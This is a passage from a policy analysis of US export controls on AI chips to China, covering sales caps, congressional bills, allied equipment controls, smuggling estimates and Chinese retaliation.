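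One B300 performs 8-bit operations about as fast as 2.5 H200s, so by that measure the cap is equivalent to 360,000 B300s. But the B300 can also work with 4-bit numbers, which the H200's processor does not support directly. IFP's conversion rate of about 3.8 H100s to one B300 accounts for this and lowers the equivalent to about 237,000 B300s. The 2.5 rate is fairer for work that needs 8-bit precision, and the 3.8 rate is fairer for work that can use 4 bits.

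The table's last column estimates how sales at the cap would affect the American lead. It converts compute ratios into months using McGuire's growth rate for training runs. It counts only Huawei's 2026 output and the H200s as Chinese compute.

| Estimate of output | Value of the cap | Compared with Huawei's output | Share of US output | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, at 2.5 H200s to one B300 | 360,000 B300s | 2.3 to 5.8 times | 5.2% | 10 to 16 months |
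| IFP, at 3.8 H200s to one B300 | 237,000 B300s | 1.5 to 3.8 times | 3.4% | 8 to 13 months |
| Epoch AI, in H100s | 900,000 H100s | about equal | 3.9% (Nvidia only) | 6 months |

The claim that the cap is at least twice Huawei's output holds only in the top row. On Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output, the two are about equal.

The comparison with Huawei is still more useful for judging the lead, because a lead in compute is a ratio and a sale that is small for the United States can double China's compute. The share of American output better indicates what American customers would give up.

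The losses in the table are probably too high, because Chinese developers also use smuggled and rented chips. If smugglers divert 4 percent of US output, China starts from a larger stock. If Huawei also reaches IFP's high estimate, the loss in the top row falls from ten months to about five. The actual deliveries were far too small to shorten the US lead by even one month.

The cap limits how many chips are sold, and the customer checks are supposed to limit who uses them. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS found "significant verification challenges" with these checks, because buyers can redirect chips once the chips are inside China and the most likely buyers have documented ties to the military. Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a "Chinese Military Company", was one of the first two companies to receive H200s.

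Lutnick defended the conditions, telling Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" them. McGuire thinks no permissive rule can be both enforceable and safe, and wants to ban all AI chip exports to China. His doubts about enforcement are well founded, but they mainly concern military use. Officials could keep the lead at a chosen size by lowering the cap, without knowing how each buyer uses its chips.

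### Congress and the White House

Congress first tried to limit sales through the GAIN AI Act, written by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), BIS put the act's core principles into the January rule.

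The AI OVERWATCH Act goes further. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it, and the committee approved it 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a license for chips such as the H200, and Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale. Commerce would have to refuse licenses for anything more powerful, including Nvidia's top Blackwell chips.

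Mast's bill also aimed to stop Nvidia from designing chips to fit within the export rules, as it had with the H20. It would have required Commerce to deny licenses for any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, that reached the processing thresholds of the H200's tier. Nvidia could still have applied to sell China the H200, but not a newer chip of similar power. The bill would also have canceled existing licenses and frozen new ones until the administration gave Congress a strategy for staying ahead.

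The notification procedure gives Congress limited power to stop a sale. Mast borrowed it from the law on arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval since the 1970s. None blocked a sale, because Congress usually needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to overcome a veto. Khawam explains that Congress's real influence comes earlier, when the State Department consults committee leaders in private and generally waits if one of them objects. The chip procedure would not have much effect unless the Commerce Department did the same.

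Sacks opposed the bill, replying "Correct" to a social media post that described it as an attack on presidential authority. But Banks presented his Senate version in July as a way to write the administration's own H200 rule into law. He secured its place in the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing called this and two related measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

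Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among congressional leaders. On December 3 he agreed to attach the act to the final defense package, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and a bill on tracking exported chips. At the hearing with Huang, which he opened that morning, he said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

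As of December 4, the package was not yet law, and its sponsors had not released the final text. Faisal describes a version that bars Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and restricts remote access. This would not end H200 sales, so it falls well short of the complete ban McGuire wants. It would freeze the limit one generation below Blackwell, but after the 18 months officials could raise it again and return to something like the sliding scale.

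## Can the largest lead be held? Allies, leaks and Chinese retaliation

Congress can decide what Nvidia sells to China, but it has much less control over the Dutch and Japanese companies that sell chipmaking equipment there, over smugglers, and over Beijing's response. Critics who want narrow controls argue that an open-ended aim makes all three harder to manage, because as the list of restricted goods grows, allies lose more trade and cooperate less, there are more goods to smuggle, and China has more reason to make those goods itself.

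### The Cold War precedent

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) makes this case from the history of CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed from 1949 to 1994 on what not to sell the Soviet bloc. It concludes that controls expand, that the target gets much of the technology anyway, and that enforcement turns the allies against one another.

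CoCom's members meant to restrict only goods of military value, but the controls spread further. Most advanced technology also has civilian uses, US presidents used the controls to punish Soviet behavior such as the invasion of Afghanistan, and members of Congress attacked officials who seemed lax. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on restricting personal computers that were on sale almost everywhere. A fixed technical threshold is especially prone to this problem because ordinary goods eventually cross it as technology improves, so the controls cover more goods without anyone adding to the list.

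Lind and Mastanduno also say the controls have grown since 2022. In October 2023 BIS extended license requirements to another 43 countries. In December 2024 it added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. One Biden administration official told them of a daily fight to keep the controls narrow against pressure from the Pentagon and other agencies.

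CoCom also leaked. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents were stealing foreign technology, and some Western companies knowingly broke the rules. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold milling machines that a Soviet shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused until it learned that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. When Washington extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline, European governments told them to ignore the embargo and fulfill their contracts.

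Even so, the United States kept its lead, and Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls plausibly helped, though nobody measured by how much. In 1978 a Pentagon official wrote that controls had contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics. The Defense Department later put the lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s. These figures are hard to reconcile, so they don't reliably show how many years CoCom added to the lead.

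Most of the differences between CoCom's Cold War controls and today's controls on China make today's harder to maintain. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was never more than a tenth of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China. Soviet factories struggled to use stolen technology, whereas Chinese companies are good at absorbing and improving what they get.

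Lind and Mastanduno give little weight to one difference that favors the controls. A few milling machines can serve a shipyard for many years, but AI developers need hundreds of thousands of chips and have to keep buying newer ones, so smugglers must work on an industrial scale indefinitely. Lind and Mastanduno also say that controls leak badly and that the scarcity they cause makes Chinese engineers more inventive. Both claims can be partly true, but they are in tension because the more chips leak, the less scarcity there is.

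Their advice to limit controls to a few technologies counts against seeking the largest possible lead only if officials can't limit that aim to a few technologies too. The history since 2022 suggests that keeping the aim that narrow is difficult.

### What the Dutch and Japanese agreed to

The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips. Its best machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and Feith credits US and Dutch coordination since 2019 with helping to keep China from the frontier of chipmaking. The allies have since argued about the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

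The United States imposed the October 2022 controls alone. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS warned in *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, 2023) that acting alone would give foreign firms a strong commercial incentive to "backfill", or sell China what American firms no longer could. She also described the controls as a bet that damaging China's capabilities now was worth more than keeping leverage for later.

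In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment, without naming China as the target. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, called this a political success and credited persistent diplomacy and the goodwill from cooperating against Russia. But neither country matched every American restriction. For example, neither barred its citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip plants, as Washington had.

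Much of the allies' reluctance is about money. Japan resisted extending the controls to chemicals, which it sells to China in large quantities. The Dutch government declined to intervene when Washington criticized ASML for filling Chinese orders for DUV machines. US officials also asked ASML to stop maintaining machines it had already sold, which would have broken its contracts. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had accepted limits only "under significant duress".

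Because Washington announced its rules before its partners did, Chinese chipmakers had time to stockpile DUV machines. SMIC used such machines to reach 7 nanometers, so the attempt to hold China at 14 failed. Lind and Mastanduno add that SMIC has made 5-nanometer chips, though only a small share were usable, while McGuire says the equipment controls have kept it stuck at 7. Both accounts can be right if SMIC can make 5-nanometer chips only in small numbers. Incomplete allied cooperation let China advance further than Washington wanted, but the controls still seem to have kept it well short of the frontier.

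### The toolmakers' complaint and the MATCH Act

American toolmakers complain that if they alone face restrictions, their competitors get the orders. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes gaps in the controls that let China buy advanced tools from non-US suppliers and put American producers at a disadvantage. Feith, who wants tighter controls, makes the same complaint about Dutch and Japanese sales.

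In the longer term, foreign companies may remove American parts from their products to escape US jurisdiction. After Washington restricted satellite exports, the American share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. Lind and Mastanduno blame the restrictions, though other causes may have contributed. A loss on that scale would matter in an industry that pays for research out of sales.

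This complaint could justify either looser or stricter controls. If a Japanese company takes an American company's orders, Washington could loosen its own controls or get Japan to tighten its controls. Supporters of the largest possible lead prefer the second remedy and are pursuing it through the MATCH Act.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would give officials 60 days to list the equipment that China cannot mass-produce at a quality close to the market leader's. Diplomats would then ask allied countries that supply it to ban its sale to China. After 150 days, which officials could extend once by up to 90, the United States would claim jurisdiction over the equipment of any country that had not complied, restrict the use of American components in it, or both.

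The bill's list would include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance, but foreign-owned plants already operating in China could keep buying them. Choosing tools that China cannot yet make is a sensible way to keep controls narrow, because those tools are the hardest to replace. A much broader part of the bill would deny nearly everything that US export law covers, including repairs, to any plant owned by Huawei or the chipmaker Hua Hong, even if the plant makes only old kinds of chips.

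ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* expects a statute to make the controls almost impossible to change, whereas an administration can now change them at will. That seems too strong for the April version of the bill, which would expire after five years, though the controls would still outlast a change of president.

European governments have objected strongly. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's own controls did not leak. However, the American complaint is mostly about sales that European law allows.

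China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). If China's share stays the same, the loss would equal about half of ASML's sales in China.

Threats might still work. The Dutch gave way under pressure in 2023, and ASML's machines contain American components that the company would struggle to replace quickly. But each threat gives ASML and its suppliers another reason to find substitutes for those components, which would weaken later threats.

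### How many chips leak

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of AI compute were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from chips leaving lawful supply chains and from chips on sale in China.

The supply-side evidence consists of indictments and press investigations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found about 86,000.

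The analysts lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They then raised it to account for undetected cases. Drawing on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, they guessed that investigators detect 25 percent of diverted chips, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Most of the uncertainty in their estimate comes from this detection rate. If 150,000 of the chips in known cases reached China, the true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, 1.5 million at 10 percent, and under 190,000 at 80 percent.

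For the Chinese side, the analysts multiplied the number of gray-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use these sellers. That gave a median of about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the supply side. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because each range spans roughly a factor of ten.

Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, could document only 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities over about six months and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. C4ADS considers this almost certainly an undercount, and the gap between its findings and the customs figures suggests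 that investigators working document by document will miss most of the trade.

The inquiry into Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed shows that a manufacturer can count its chips after delivery and still lose track of more than a third of them. It has not established where the missing 50,000 chips went. Huang told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips to China, according to a news summary published alongside 葉's article.

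Smuggling on this scale shrinks the lead but does not erase it. If training runs grow at the rate McGuire gives, the median estimate of smuggling would shorten the American lead in compute by about four months, and the full range of estimates implies two to seven months.

If the US sold China H200s but withheld Blackwells, the demand for smuggled Blackwells would remain. Buyers wanted Blackwells most, and they made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 and more than half of the smuggled computing power. Selling lagging chips could still reduce some smuggling, since Epoch AI thinks the 2025 ban on the H20 increased the incentive to smuggle.

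### The November 2026 rule

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally allowed. For a time, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could apparently buy Blackwells outright. According to Feith, this gap opened in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader Biden rule without replacing it, and BIS issued guidance against the practice a year later.

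BIS then issued a rule, in force since November 19, 2026, to stop companies from getting around chip export limits through data centers in third countries. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere if it knows that the data center receiving them will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

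The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of processing power used in the 2022 rule. An H200 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H200s. BIS counts linked data centers together. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

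The rule also requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries.

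A cluster of 750 H200s is far too small to train a leading model, so the rule should hinder training more than everyday use. A company that only wants to run a finished model could rent smaller clusters in several unconnected data centers. Enforcement also depends on what the exporter knows about the customer. Lind and Mastanduno cite a finding that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in days, while officials may need years to expose it.

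The rule expands the controls again. In 2022 BIS restricted what companies could ship to China, and now it also regulates who may rent a chip in Brazil. The change closed a gap, but it brought five more countries under American licensing.

### Retaliation

China supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to US controls. It has also warned South Korean firms not to sell American military contractors equipment that relies on Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Lind and Mastanduno write that Trump lifted restrictions on H20 chips and chip design software in the summer of 2025, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on minerals.

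The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the clearest sign that Chinese retaliation works. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a license to receive American technology. In September 2025 it extended the license requirement to any company at least half owned by a listed one. The next month China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. In November both governments suspended their measures for a year.

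Feith, who supported the American rule, says the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened retaliation, leaving listed companies free to keep buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027, without explanation.

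Beijing can therefore influence how large the "largest possible" lead can be. But the Affiliates Rule would have made existing restrictions harder to evade. It did not add a technology to the list and was not intended to widen the gap in one. A government that wanted only a two-year lead would also need to stop evasion, and could face the same threat.

Chinese official media say the United States is trying to coerce third countries as well as China. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) highlights the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, who called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise". Beijing has an obvious interest in encouraging that dispute. Sullivan's wording also gives Chinese officials little reason to wait for controls to ease. Under the sliding scale, a Chinese company could expect to buy today's best machine in a few years,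 but it could not expect that if the United States sought the largest possible lead.

### Did the controls create China's drive for self-reliance?

Feith replies that Beijing sought self-reliance long before the 2022 controls. He is right about the government, which set up its main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014. The controls had more effect on the incentives of Chinese companies. A chipmaker that could buy ASML's machines had little reason to risk its production on unproven Chinese ones. Once chipmakers could not buy ASML's machines, Chinese toolmakers gained customers they could not have won on quality.

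Spending has moved in the same direction. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the latest phase of the Big Fund concentrates on lithography and chip design software, two of the areas where US and allied controls hurt most. Huawei is building a large research center for chipmaking equipment and has hired former employees of ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research. ASML argues that the MATCH Act would speed this up, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has sales to protect, but its argument applies to any toolmaker whose Chinese customers cannot buy elsewhere.

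So far the effort has not made up for what the controls took away. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than public estimates suggested, its total computing power would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. Epoch AI thinks the figure could be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

Strict controls tend to look best early on, because they limit China's chip supply almost at once, while China needs many years to build a new toolmaking industry. In January 2023, Kilcrease wrote that China could not recover in the short term but that the long-term success of the strategy was "on much shakier ground". Four years of controls have supported her short-term forecast, but that is too little time to test her long-term one.
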